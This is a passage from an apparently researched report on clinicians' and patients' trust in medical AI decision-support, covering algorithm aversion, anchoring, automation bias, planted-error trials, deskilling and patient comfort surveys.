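The Danish physicians may have behaved differently because they could not check the advice. A radiologist told that a lung has collapsed can look for the collapse on the X-ray, whoever suggested it. The Danish physicians received one word, "positive" or "negative", and could judge it only by its source. This explanation would also fit Wolff's experiments on moral advice, in which people could read the arguments and the label made no meaningful difference. None of these experiments varied how easily people could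 check the advice, so this is a hypothesis.

Stated trust still predicts reliance to some extent. In *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, Küper, Lodde and colleagues (2025) surveyed 223 dermatologists and found that those more inclined to trust technology in general trusted the system more, and that those who trusted it more tended to rely on it somewhat more. But to know whether its doctors use a system well, a hospital has to look at their decisions as well as their questionnaire answers.

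### First cases and visible errors

Once a doctor starts using a system, she judges it by her own experience as well as by what she has heard, but a few cases are a poor sample. Suppose a machine is right 90 per cent of the time and 100 doctors each try it on ten patients. About 35 of them will see no errors, and about seven will see three or more. The first group may conclude that the machine is almost perfect, and the second that it is barely usable.

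Early bad luck is likely to have a more lasting effect than early good luck. The 35 doctors who trust the machine too much will keep using it and eventually see its errors. But if the seven unlucky doctors stop using it, they will never see the many right answers that would have changed their minds.

People also seem to judge a machine's errors more harshly than a person's. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey showed this in *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), using experiments with participants who were not clinicians. The participants chose whether to rely on a statistical model or a human forecaster to predict, for example, how well business students would do. Those who had watched the model make forecasts, and so had seen it err, were less likely to choose it, even if they had also seen it outperform the human.

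The term "algorithm aversion" now covers any tendency to reject advice from an algorithm that people would accept from a human. The medical reference service epocrates reports that this aversion appears in 75 per cent of studies of algorithmic advice and is strongest among experts. The percentage doesn't show how strong the aversion is, or distinguish people who distrust a machine from the start, as many of the Danish physicians did, from people who lose trust after seeing an error.

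The two cases need different remedies. Training and local test results might help doctors who are wary of a new system. A doctor who has just seen three errors in ten cases needs to know how often the system was wrong for other doctors. If the 100 doctors pooled their results, they would have 1,000 cases with about 100 errors, and she could see that she had been unlucky. Pooling works only if someone finds out which outputs were wrong.

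### Workload, colleagues and blame

Doctors can also come to use a system less when they have no particular reason to doubt its advice. Yesil (2026), in *Doctors Stop Using ED AI As Shifts Progress*, describes a four-week trial of SHAKED, a decision-support program built on several large language models, in a busy emergency department. The trial followed 1,138 patients in two parallel units, one of which had the program. Expert reviewers judged 99 of 100 sampled outputs clinically appropriate, but use fell from 68 to 30 per cent over the study.

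Each additional hour on shift lowered the odds that a doctor would open the program by 28 per cent. At that rate, a doctor who used it for 60 per cent of patients at the start of a shift would use it for about 29 per cent after four hours and 10 per cent after eight.

Yesil blames fatigue, which could explain the decline within a shift. It explains the decline over the whole trial less convincingly, unless doctors were more tired in the fourth week than in the first. The novelty may have worn off, or doctors may have decided that the program was not worth the time it took. Patients stayed an average of 4.9 hours in both units, so doctors had little sign that the program was speeding up their work. They also used it selectively, and their odds of using it were about three times as high for radiology consultations. Patients lose the benefit of good advice whether doctors reject it or never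 open the program.

Clinicians influence each other's trust in AI partly through what they reveal about their own use of it. *Recalibrating AI in clinical decision-making* (2026) identifies five ways of relating to AI from 29 interviews with clinicians in various roles: withdrawn, concealed, selective, cautious and routine. Clinicians moved between them as the risk, their responsibility and the clinical context changed, so a doctor who uses a system routinely for one decision may withdraw from it for another.

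Concealed use is the most troublesome of the five for a hospital. If a doctor hides that an AI influenced her decision, her colleagues can't learn from her successes or warn her about errors they have seen. Managers may also conclude that staff distrust a system they are in fact using. The influence of the workplace is also hard to measure. Danish physicians in clinics with more technology were more willing to use the AI, but doctors who like technology may choose to work there.

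Fear of blame seems to vary between countries. Rock Health's *AI Is in the Doctor's Bag* reports that nearly 70 per cent of American family physicians surveyed wanted medico-legal protections before they would trust AI tools, and 81 per cent wanted more training. When Huang and colleagues asked the Danish physicians what had influenced their use of the AI, none mentioned liability. Denmark compensates injured patients without assigning responsibility to individual doctors, who rarely face sanctions. The law may explain some of the difference, but so may the questions, because the Danish physicians answered in their own words and weren't prompted about legal risk.

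### Taking part of the advice

Trust does not lead to a simple choice between accepting and rejecting. Venkatesh Sivaraman, then a doctoral student at Carnegie Mellon University, and his colleagues asked 24 intensive-care clinicians to think aloud as they treated four simulated patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. An AI trained on more than 18,000 patients recommended treatments. Healthcare in Europe's *Assistance of AI in the decision-making process of clinicians* (2023) describes the four patterns that the researchers found:

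- Clinicians who ignored the AI mostly decided before looking at its recommendation.
- Those who relied on it accepted at least part of its advice in every decision.
- Those who considered it thought about each recommendation, then accepted or rejected it whole.
- Those who negotiated accepted some parts of a recommendation and not others in at least one decision.

Most participants negotiated. Such a small study can't show how common each pattern is elsewhere, or whether negotiating led to better treatment.

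A larger experiment addressed the second point. Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, gave 228 American critical care physicians up to six complex sepsis cases. For each case, the physicians chose how much fluid to give or remove and what dose of drugs to use to raise blood pressure. Five sepsis experts had already rated every possible choice. The AI's advice was often poor, and physicians who always followed its single recommendation would have chosen an optimal treatment only 31.8 per cent of the time. Physicians who saw that recommendation chose an optimal treatment 56.3 per cent of the time, compared with 47.1 per cent without any AI advice, a difference that was not statistically significant.

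The physicians did not achieve this simply by ignoring bad advice. When the recommendation was poor, they often chose a treatment one step away from it, such as the same drug dose with a little more fluid. They did so 38.8 per cent of the time, compared with 25.5 per cent for physicians without advice. This increase could have been due to chance. But when the recommendation was good, they chose neighbouring treatments less often than physicians without advice, and the difference between their responses to good and poor advice was clear. When the advice was poor, neighbouring treatments were far more likely to be optimal than ones further away.

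A few physicians wrote that the AI had made them think harder about the patient. Poor advice can therefore be useful to a doctor who treats it as a draft. A hospital that logged only whether she accepted or overrode the recommendation would count her improved version as a rejection.

### Holding on to a first judgement

Doctors who have already made up their minds tend to stay close to their first answer, a tendency psychologists call anchoring. Küper and colleagues recorded dermatologists' judgments before and after they saw an AI's advice. Each dermatologist classified 24 skin lesions as benign or malignant, so whenever the dermatologist and the AI disagreed, exactly one of them was right.

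The published counts imply that the dermatologists and the AI disagreed 1,953 times. The AI was right in 1,384 of these cases, or 71 per cent, but the dermatologists kept their own answers 89 per cent of the time. They corrected 139 of their errors but gave up 82 right answers, so the advice raised their accuracy by only about 1 percentage point. If they had accepted the AI's answer every time, their accuracy would have risen by about 15 points.

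The dermatologists were also poor at judging when to change their minds. They switched in 10 per cent of the disagreements where the AI was right and 14 per cent of those where it was wrong. More experienced dermatologists relied on the AI slightly less. The researchers decided when the AI would be wrong, so the 71 per cent doesn't show how a real system would perform. Still, the reluctance to switch is striking in a group with an average of 15 years' experience.

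These dermatologists may also have distrusted the AI, so anchoring is not the only possible explanation. Gaube and colleagues cite research in which people gave other people's advice less weight than their own judgement, so some of the effect probably isn't specific to machines. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, physicians who recorded their own answers before consulting GPT-4 scored slightly lower than those who consulted it first, which is consistent with anchoring.

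Many experienced clinicians deliberately make their own decision before consulting AI. For *Exploring the Views of Dermatologists, General Practitioners, and Melanographers*, Partridge, Gillespie and colleagues (2025) interviewed 30 clinicians who screen for or diagnose melanoma, most of them in Australia and New Zealand. Experienced clinicians typically relied on their own judgement and used AI afterwards to reassure themselves. They saw it as a genuine second opinion only in a small number of uncertain cases, and some were wary of letting it influence them at all.

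A doctor who consults the machine only when she is unsure protects her independence and gets practice in deciding. She also loses much of the machine's value, because she will miss the errors she makes confidently.

### False alarms

One dermatologist in these interviews had given up on a tool that compares photographs of a patient's skin over time and circles anything that has changed. The dermatologist said, "we turn off all the AI, because it circles so many things". Most of the changes were presumably real, but they weren't ones a dermatologist needed to know about.

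Such a tool can become a burden. Suppose it circles 20 marks on each patient, and one patient in 200 has a melanoma among those marks. The dermatologist will check 4,000 marks for each melanoma, which takes about 11 hours at ten seconds a mark. If she would have found nine out of ten of these melanomas without the tool, finding each additional one takes about 111 hours of checking.

The doctor may be right to switch the tool off if she has a better use for the time she spends checking its circles. But this is hard for her to judge, because she notices every unnecessary circle immediately and may never hear about a melanoma that the tool would have caught after she turned it off. False alarms can therefore make doctors trust the tool less than they should, even when each doctor reports her own experience accurately. A developer could reduce the burden by having the tool circle only the changes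 most likely to matter, but it would then miss some melanomas.

### Information the machine lacks

Clinicians often reject advice because they have information the machine lacks. The intensive-care clinicians in Sivaraman's first study worried that the AI could not consider a patient's general appearance. A melanographer, a technician who photographs skin to screen for melanoma, told Partridge and colleagues that AI can't feel whether a lesion is rough or soft, or ask whether it itches.

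Huang and colleagues note that departing from a machine's output for such reasons need not be an error. But extra information usually justifies adjusting an estimate rather than discarding it. Suppose a machine estimates a patient's risk of deteriorating at 30 per cent, and the doctor notices that the patient looks grey. If that look is three times as common in patients who go on to deteriorate as in those who don't, the odds rise from 3:7 to 9:7, a risk of about 56 per cent, which the doctor could not calculate without the machine's estimate.

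The calculation also assumes that the machine has not already used the same information in another form. If the patient looks grey because his blood pressure is low, and the machine has already used his blood pressure, multiplying by three counts much of the evidence twice. Doctors seem to find this hard to adjust for. In a second part of the Danish experiment, physicians saw an AI result and a dipstick result. Some were told that the AI had already taken the dipstick into account, so the dipstick added little or nothing. They still changed their estimates almost as much as physicians who believed the two results were independent. A doctor who is sure she knows more than the machine may therefore be partly mistaken, and seeing a list of the machine's inputs won't necessarily correct this.

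### When refusal is reasonable

Rejecting correct advice counts as under-reliance, but it can be sensible given the evidence available at the time. A doctor with a new system may know only the developer's accuracy figures, which were measured on patients unlike hers. Even if her hospital has checked 30 cases and the system was right in 27, its true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 73 to 98 per cent. She has good reason not to defer yet, at least where an error would be serious.

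When the evidence for a tool is thin, it is easier to justify giving its advice less weight than ignoring it. Suppose a Danish physician puts the probability of infection at 50 per cent, but suspects that the AI tool may be worthless and give positive results to 60 per cent of patients whether or not they are infected. If she thinks the tool is equally likely to be worthless or to work as stated, a negative result should still lower her estimate to about 38 per cent, half the drop she should make if she fully believed the stated accuracy. A drop of less than three points would be justified only if she thought the tool had less than a 12 per cent chance of working as stated. That much doubt is hard to defend in an experiment that asked physicians to assume the tool had clinical approval.

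Evidence that is strong for most patients can also be weak for a particular patient. Before their experiment, Sivaraman and colleagues tested the sepsis AI on the records of 6,928 patients. Overall, its recommendations were associated with better outcomes than the original doctors' decisions. The advantage disappeared in complex cases, where patients' suitable treatments varied widely or they had abnormal signs in several organ systems. In those cases the estimates slightly favoured the doctors, though the difference could have been due to chance. A doctor who usually follows this system but resists it in complex cases is responding well to the evidence. The test patients also came from the same database as the patients used to train the AI, so a doctor at another hospital has further reason for caution.

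A doctor can more easily defend refusing to rely on a system if she can say what evidence would change her mind. If she objects that it has not been tested on patients with kidney failure, the hospital can test that, and she has a reason to reconsider if the result is good. A general objection, such as one Danish physician's "I don't trust AI yet", leaves the hospital with nothing specific to test and the doctor with no result that would give her a reason to reconsider.

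A doctor may also reject a recommendation about life support because she weighs the values differently, and no test could settle that disagreement. If she then dismisses the well-tested survival estimate on the same screen, she is rejecting evidence that she and the patient's family need.

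## How wrong advice gets accepted

The dermatologists studied by Küper and colleagues mostly resisted the AI's advice, but some of the advice they accepted was wrong. A doctor can accept a system's mistake even if she resisted its advice on the previous case. Once the system gives her an answer, she may look for less evidence, move her own estimate towards that answer, and interpret the remaining findings in light of it. If the patient's outcome then seems to fit, she has no reason to think she made a mistake. Researchers have observed each of these steps in separate experiments.

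### Commission and omission

Psychologists who studied airline pilots in the 1990s divided the mistakes people make with automated systems into two kinds. An error of commission is following a wrong output when other available information contradicts it. For example, a doctor prescribes an antibiotic that a program recommends, although the patient's chart records an allergy to it. An error of omission is failing to act because the system gave no prompt, although other evidence called for action. For example, a nurse sees a patient's urine output falling but does nothing because the kidney alarm is silent. Omissions are harder for a hospital to find afterwards because it can list every recommendation its staff followed but not the warnings the system failed to give.

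*What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) describes an early experiment by Mosier and colleagues on commission errors, in which people follow wrong automated advice. During a simulated engine fire, an automated checklist told pilots to shut down the engine that was not burning. Three-quarters of them did, even though the cockpit instruments showed that the other engine was on fire. Only a quarter of pilots using a traditional checklist made the same mistake.

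Jovchevski and colleagues also separate weak from strong automation bias. In the weak form, a person follows the system without checking easily available evidence that contradicts it. In the strong form, the person knows about the evidence and follows the system anyway. The doctor who never opened the allergy page shows weak bias, and one who read it but assumed the program had allowed for it shows strong bias. A more prominent allergy warning would probably help the first doctor but do little for the second. Jovchevski and colleagues compare the weak form to negligence and see the strong form as an unwarranted transfer of trust. They apply neither label when no contrary evidence was available or the workload left no reasonable chance to check.

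Strong bias is hard to identify from the decision alone, because following a machine against some of the evidence can be right. Suppose a program is right in 95 of 100 similar cases, and the doctor notices a sign that is five times as common when the program is wrong as when it is right. If the program has not already used that sign, the odds that it is right fall from 19:1 to 19:5, which is still a probability of about 79 per cent. Weighing the sign and still following the program is therefore sound, but a doctor who dismissed the sign on the assumption that computers know best would make the same decision for a bad reason.

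### Noticing a bad recommendation without rechecking the patient

In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025), 38 intensive-care physicians each treated six patients with sepsis in a simulated ward with a mannequin, a monitor, a paper chart and an experimenter playing the nurse. They chose doses of fluid and of a drug that raises blood pressure, saw an AI's recommended doses, and chose again. Two of the six recommendations were unsafe, including one to sharply increase the drug for a patient whose blood pressure was already high. *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour*, a companion paper, reports that doctors who had tried out the cases beforehand agreed with 93 per cent of the ratings of recommendations as safe or unsafe.

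The physicians also said whether they would stop the recommendation if a machine were about to carry it out. They would have stopped 83 per cent of the unsafe recommendations and 29 per cent of the safe ones. The paper's abstract gives 92 per cent for the unsafe ones, but this includes physicians who only asked for a senior opinion. About 13 of the 76 unsafe recommendations would have gone ahead unless a senior colleague stepped in, and in about six of those cases the physician had not asked for a senior opinion.

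Eye-tracking glasses worked for 19 of the physicians and recorded where they looked. They looked at the AI's screen 37 per cent more after an unsafe recommendation than after a safe one, but did not look more at the monitor or the chart. Most evidently saw that something was wrong with the dose, but few went back to the patient's data to find out why. They may not have needed to, since they had examined the patient minutes earlier.

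The experiment included that first examination, but a busy doctor might skip it if the recommendation is already on the screen when she arrives. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* reports that clinicians deferred more when they saw an AI's suggestion before forming their own judgement.

Colleagues can also persuade a physician to accept wrong advice. Each physician faced one unsafe case in which the nurse argued up to three times for following the AI. Two physicians, both junior, gave in and accepted a recommendation they had meant to stop. Junior physicians also asked for a second opinion more often than senior ones (70 per cent against 28 per cent), which is useful only if someone senior is available.

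### The pull of a number

A computer's output can influence a doctor's decision even if the doctor doesn't adopt it outright. In *The influence of explainable vs non-explainable clinical decision support systems* (Laxar, Eitenberger and colleagues, 2023), 32 physicians in Vienna had four hours to assess the records of 59 critically ill patients. For each patient, the physicians estimated the chance of survival with intensive care, saw a computer's estimate, and estimated again. They then chose between intensive care and palliative care, assuming the pandemic had left too few beds.

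The physicians typically moved their estimates a third of the way towards the computer's figure, or about 4 percentage points. In 30 per cent of cases they did not move at all, and in the rest they tended to move halfway. Yet they rated their overall trust in the software at only 4 out of 10. They had some awareness of its influence, since those who said it had affected them more had moved further.

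Moving part of the way towards a second estimate is often sensible. Laxar and colleagues did not test whether the advice was right, so their result shows how far it moved physicians, not how many errors they accepted. But a physician who moves partway towards wrong advice still takes on part of its error, which can be enough to change a decision. In the study's data, each extra point of estimated survival went with 16 per cent higher odds of admission to intensive care, and a patient with an estimate of about 50 per cent had an even chance of admission. If a physician correctly estimates 50 per cent, the software gives 20, and she moves only a third of the way towards it, she ends at 40 and the patient's chance of admission falls to about 18 per cent.

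The physicians also worked faster as the session went on, spending a median of 198 seconds on the first patient and 152 on the last. They gave the advice about the same weight throughout. Practice may explain the speed, but if they were reading less of each record, they were weighing the computer's figure against less evidence.

### Reading the same findings differently

A wrong output can also change how a doctor interprets evidence she does look at. Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026), in *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, gave 20 radiology residents written reports of 15 invented breast-imaging cases. Each report ended with an AI's estimate of cancer risk. For each case, half the residents saw a sound estimate, and the other half saw one that differed from it by 33 to 80 percentage points.

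Residents early in their training graded the findings correctly 57 per cent of the time when the AI's risk estimate was accurate and 39 per cent when it was wrong. Their rate of correct decisions about what to do next fell further, from 77 to 45 per cent. When the case was a cancer, they made the correct decision 23 times out of 25 with an accurate estimate and 12 times out of 25 when the estimate was too low. Advanced residents, who had completed a rotation in breast imaging, did about equally well with accurate and wrong estimates (91 and 89 per cent). They also recognised the wrong estimates, giving them a median confidence rating of 1 out of 5, while the early-stage residents gave them 3.

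Every resident worked with an estimate, so the study cannot separate the harm done by a wrong estimate from the loss of the help a sound one gives. Some of the fall reflects that loss, because a sound estimate practically tells a beginner the answer.

The advanced residents seemed unaffected by wrong advice, which does not fit well with earlier work. According to Jovchevski and colleagues, Dratsch and colleagues found in 2023 that wrong recommendations significantly lowered radiologists' accuracy in reading mammograms at every level of experience, though less experienced radiologists were more likely to follow them. The newer study had only ten advanced residents, and its planted errors were large. In aviation, Mosier and colleagues found that experienced pilots made more errors of omission than inexperienced ones. Experience probably helps a doctor most when the error contradicts something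 she knows well, and less when the system stays silent and she has no particular reason to look for a problem.

### Planted errors and trained physicians

Teaching doctors about the weaknesses of AI is an obvious remedy. The preprint *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 randomised trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan who had taken a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations.

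Physicians with sound advice scored 84.9 per cent for diagnostic reasoning, and those with flawed advice scored 73.3 per cent. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14.0 percentage points. The leading diagnosis was right in 90.5 per cent of cases in the first group and 76.1 per cent in the second. About 70 per cent of participants in both groups chose to consult ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

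These averages understate the effect of the flawed advice, because half the advice in the second group was sound. If both groups did equally well on the cases with sound advice, the second group's leading diagnosis was right in only about 62 per cent of those with flawed advice. If the 30 per cent who did not consult ChatGPT also did as well as the first group, the figure for those who did would be about 49 per cent.

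Automation bias can't be assumed to explain that whole fall, because this trial also lacked a group without advice. If the physicians would have been right 75 per cent of the time on their own, sound advice would have raised their accuracy by about 15 points, and flawed advice would have lowered it by about 13 in the affected cases. Harm from flawed advice would then account for a little under half of the difference, and the rest would be the benefit of sound advice that the second group didn't receive.

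The trial also did not include untrained physicians, who might have done worse, so it can't show whether the 20 hours of training helped. It does show that the training did not make physicians reliable at catching errors. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) have since run a trial of prompts meant to counter the problem, reported in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*.

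### Why experience may not correct the mistake

A doctor who accepts wrong advice at first might discover the error from what happens to her patients. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested this in two experiments with physicians recruited online. Both used an invented disease and an unproven drug. An AI had supposedly labelled 30 patients as highly sensitive to the drug and 30 as having low sensitivity. The physicians saw the 60 patients one at a time, decided whether to treat each, and learned immediately whether that patient had recovered.

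The labels did not predict how well the drug worked. In the first experiment, with 105 physicians, 70 per cent of patients recovered with the drug and 20 per cent without it, whatever their label, so its true effect was 50 percentage points. The physicians nevertheless gave it to 89 per cent of the patients labelled highly sensitive and 56 per cent of the others. Afterwards, on a scale from 0 to 100, they rated its effectiveness at 69.5 for the first group and 51 for the second. They were almost exactly right about the low-sensitivity patients but overestimated the drug's effect in those labelled highly sensitive.

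In the second experiment, with 118 physicians, the drug had no effect, and 70 per cent of patients recovered with or without it. The physicians treated 78 per cent of the supposedly sensitive patients and 37 per cent of the rest. They rated the drug's effectiveness at 67.6 for the first group and 47.2 for the second, though the correct rating for both was zero.

When doctors choose treatment based on the label, they change the evidence they see. The table shows what an average doctor would have seen among the 30 patients with each label, calculated from the treatment and recovery rates.

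| Experiment and label | Treated | Treated and recovered | Untreated | Untreated and recovered | All recoveries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug works, high sensitivity | 26.8 | 18.8 | 3.2 | 0.6 | 19.4 |
| Drug works, low sensitivity | 16.7 | 11.7 | 13.3 | 2.7 | 14.4 |
| Drug useless, high sensitivity | 23.5 | 16.4 | 6.5 | 4.6 | 21.0 |
| Drug useless, low sensitivity | 11.0 | 7.7 | 19.0 | 13.3 | 21.0 |

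When the drug worked, about five more patients recovered in the high-sensitivity group, but only because the physicians had treated more of them. The difference looks like confirmation of the label. To discover the error, a physician had to compare treated patients across the two groups, and would have found that 70 per cent recovered in each. She also had very little evidence about how high-sensitivity patients fared without the drug. If three patients go untreated and the recovery rate without the drug is 20 per cent, there is about an even chance that none recovers, which would make the drug look indispensable.

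When the drug was useless, total recoveries did not support the label, but the number of patients who took the drug and got better did differ, 16 against 8. A physician who remembered those successes and paid less attention to the untreated patients who also recovered would conclude that the drug worked, and that it worked best where the AI said it would. Psychologists call this a causal illusion. Consistent with this explanation, physicians who treated more patients tended to rate the drug more highly, though some may have treated more because they already believed in it.

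In the experiment with the useless drug, the harm was that patients received a treatment that could not help them. In the experiment with the effective drug, the average physician left 13 low-sensitivity patients untreated, which meant between six and seven fewer recoveries, compared with one or two fewer in the other group.

The result may not be specific to AI. Vinas and colleagues had earlier found the same pattern among members of the public, in a version of the experiment that did not emphasise an AI, and neither experiment with physicians included labels from a human. In the first experiment with physicians, their general attitudes to AI and their ratings of the system's reliability made no detectable difference to whom they treated. The task gave them no other information, such as a medical history or test result, and nothing suggested that the classification was experimental. Vinas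 and colleagues think the physicians probably assumed that somebody had validated it, as they would with most classifications at work.

A doctor on a ward has more information about each patient, which should help. But results often arrive weeks later, mixed with the effects of other treatments, and she may see only a few patients of each type in a year. If 105 physicians did not work out the pattern from 60 immediate results, hospitals should not count on individual doctors to detect a mislabelled group of patients from memory.

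### Losing the skill to disagree

In the long run, relying on a machine may weaken the skills a doctor needs to notice its mistakes. Bainbridge described this danger, known as deskilling, in industrial operators. The main medical evidence comes from colonoscopy, because clinics can count how often each doctor finds a growth with the AI on and with it off.

In a 2025 observational study by Budzyń and colleagues, doctors found adenomas in 28.4 per cent of colonoscopies done without AI before their clinics began using it routinely, and in 22.4 per cent afterwards. Adenomas are growths that can become cancerous. If the patients in the two periods were comparable, doctors would have missed adenomas in about 60 more people per 1,000. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports these figures and treats them as a signal to investigate, because a before-and-after comparison can be confounded. For example,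 the later patients may have had fewer adenomas, or doctors may have reserved the AI for the patients most likely to have them.

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, found no such loss in Norway. Thirteen doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The table shows how often they found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more.

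| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group's final rate differed significantly from its first. However, the confidence interval for the experienced doctors is compatible with a fall from 28.3 to about 23 per cent, nearly as large as the one Budzyń and colleagues observed. Half of the experienced doctors got worse and half got better. Three of the inexperienced doctors performed 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase, too few to judge them individually.

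The two studies also measured different things. Budzyń and colleagues looked at colonoscopies done without AI while the doctors were still using it for others, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss of skill may be temporary and disappear once doctors stop using AI. That would reassure a clinic that gives up its system more than one that keeps it and has an outage. The experienced Norwegian doctors also gained nothing from the AI while they used it, so they may never have relied on it enough to lose any skill.

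For trainees, however, the evidence favors using AI. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reports that doctors who had trained with AI later performed better colonoscopies, though the study was retrospective and covered only six doctors. Because spotting polyps is a visual skill that doctors use many times a week, the colonoscopy results are weak evidence about whether a doctor who always sees a survival estimate would lose the ability to make her own.

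### From planted errors to real ones

The advice in experiments is wrong far more often than a usable system's would be. In the intensive-care simulation, a third of the recommendations were unsafe, and about 57 in every 1,000 were unsafe ones that physicians did not stop. If a real system gave unsafe advice 2 per cent of the time and physicians responded as they did in the simulation, 20 of every 1,000 recommendations would be unsafe. Physicians would stop about 17 of those and let three through. They would also stop 284 of the 980 safe ones.

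Physicians probably would not go on responding that way. Since 284 of their 301 interventions were directed at safe advice, they would have good reason to intervene less often, and more of the unsafe advice would then get through. Festor and colleagues also favoured detection in the simulation by making the unsafe doses extreme, putting the physicians under no time pressure, and telling them that nobody had yet tested the system on current patients. The Pakistani trial's registration on MedPath lists crowded clinics, financial incentives and fatigue after long shifts as conditions that could worsen automation bias. A short session with written cases reproduces little of this, but it also lacks the bedside information and colleagues' checks that give doctors more chances to catch an error.

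The share of errors that doctors accept also varies widely between studies. The physicians using CORA gave up right answers for wrong advice more than twice as often as Küper's dermatologists did, so a hospital can't take either rate as an estimate for its own staff.

Unlike planted-error experiments, which measure the harm from bad advice, a trial in ordinary practice also measures the benefit of good advice. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a Swedish trial of breast screening with 105,934 participants. Radiologists supported by AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard reading. If they had often dismissed cancers because the AI rated an image as low-risk, more cancers should have come to light between screenings. The rate of such cancers was 1.55 per 1,000 with AI and 1.76 without it, so any cancers missed because of the AI did not outweigh the extra ones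 it helped to find. Intensive care has no equivalent check on withdrawing life support, because a patient wrongly predicted to die may die as a result of the withdrawal, making the prediction appear correct.

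## How patients come to trust or distrust machine decisions

A doctor sees many of a system's outputs and can compare some of them with what happens to her patients, but a patient sees one or two at most and often does not know that a machine had any part in her care. In 2026 only 19 per cent of Americans aged 50 and over believed their healthcare providers used AI, and 9 per cent said a provider had ever explained its use to them, according to AARP's *Artificial intelligence usage by health care providers*. Yet 89 per cent of 1,007 clinicians surveyed that year had used AI for work in the previous 12 months, according to Thompson (2026), *Patients More Comfortable Than Doctors With AI-Driven Healthcare Decisions, Survey Finds*. Some of that use was clerical, but 53 per cent of the primary care doctors had used AI to review test results or images.

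### What patients can judge

Patients who have no track record to judge a machine by rely on what they can see around it, such as the physician who uses it. Koshmanova, Kirkove and colleagues (2026), in *Patients' and Physicians' Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis*, asked 51 patients at a Belgian hospital about a tool that would help decide whether someone needs a biopsy. About 86 per cent trusted healthcare institutions, but only 45 per cent were willing to have such a tool used in their own care, and another 45 per cent were unsure. In interviews, patients tended to place their trust in the physician, and one said, "There has to be a physician behind it." Patients also wanted a person who would answer for mistakes.

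Relying on a good doctor or hospital is sensible if they have tested the software. But a hospital can earn its reputation through surgery and nursing without ever checking the model it uses to predict survival, and patients have no easy way to find out whether it has.

Patients can easily see whether a human is present, but this may reveal little about how much a machine influenced the decision. In *Patient Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence in Health Care*, Foresman, Biro and colleagues (2025) asked 17 American patients and relatives to rate their comfort with five uses of AI from 1 to 5. A program that found a slipped disc the radiologist had missed scored 4.00. An artificial human that explained a diabetes diagnosis by video scored 1.68, even though a physician had made the diagnosis. The participants were far less comfortable with a machine that only delivered the news than with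 one that changed the diagnosis. The group was small and highly educated, but the pattern suggests that patients could be comfortable with a machine strongly influencing a decision as long as a doctor explains it to them.

Patients also care whether anyone has considered their circumstances. Longoni and colleagues proposed in 2019 that people resist medical AI partly because they believe it is less able than a doctor to account for what is unique about them, a belief called uniqueness neglect. Healthcare Dive describes 2019 experiments at Boston University in which 40 per cent of students chose an assessment when a doctor would carry it out, compared with 26 per cent when a computer would.

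The belief is sometimes correct. Suppose the daughter of the woman on the ventilator knows that her mother once recovered from a brain injury that doctors expected to kill her, and the system cannot record that. The doctor then has a reason to consider adjusting the survival estimate. But if the daughter says only that her mother is not a statistic, the doctor has no new reason to doubt the estimate, because the same was true of every patient whose estimate proved accurate. A patient who worries about being overlooked can therefore ask which facts about her the system used.

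### What surveys of comfort measure

In November 2026, the West Health-Gallup Center on Healthcare in America published the largest recent survey of this kind. Of the 5,330 American adults surveyed, 56 per cent said they would be comfortable with AI making diagnosis or treatment decisions as long as their doctor could change or override them. Only 9 per cent accepted AI making medical decisions without a doctor's review. The margin of error was 1.7 percentage points.

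| Task | AI decides and a doctor can override | A doctor decides with some help from AI | No doctor involved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewing X-rays or MRI scans | 53% | 52% | 13% |
| Deciding on medication | 49% | 45% | 11% |

People were about as comfortable with a machine making the decision as with a doctor making it, provided that a doctor could step in. The two arrangements can still differ a great deal in practice, because if the machine's decision goes ahead unless someone objects, a tired or distracted doctor lets its errors through by doing nothing.

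In a separate survey, with a margin of error of 3.3 points, 36 per cent of clinicians thought that most of their patients would be comfortable with AI decisions a doctor could override. Thompson describes a 20-point gap between patients and doctors, but this compares the share of people who would be comfortable with the share of clinicians who think most of their patients would be. A clinician who guessed that 45 per cent of her patients would be comfortable would fall outside the 36 per cent, though her guess would be only 11 points too low. Her patients may also be older and sicker than the average adult. Clinicians probably do underestimate their patients' comfort, but the surveys don't show by how much.

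Question wording seems to matter a great deal. Pew Research Center's *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare* (2026) reports a June survey of 3,488 adults, in which 47 per cent were open to AI making a diagnosis if a human did a final review and 3 per cent were open to AI doing it alone. When the same people were asked about their own doctor using AI for things like diagnosis and treatment, with no mention of a final review, 30 per cent were comfortable and 60 per cent were uncomfortable. For prescription refills, 17 per cent were open to AI working alone, an arrangement roughly like the one Utah is now testing.

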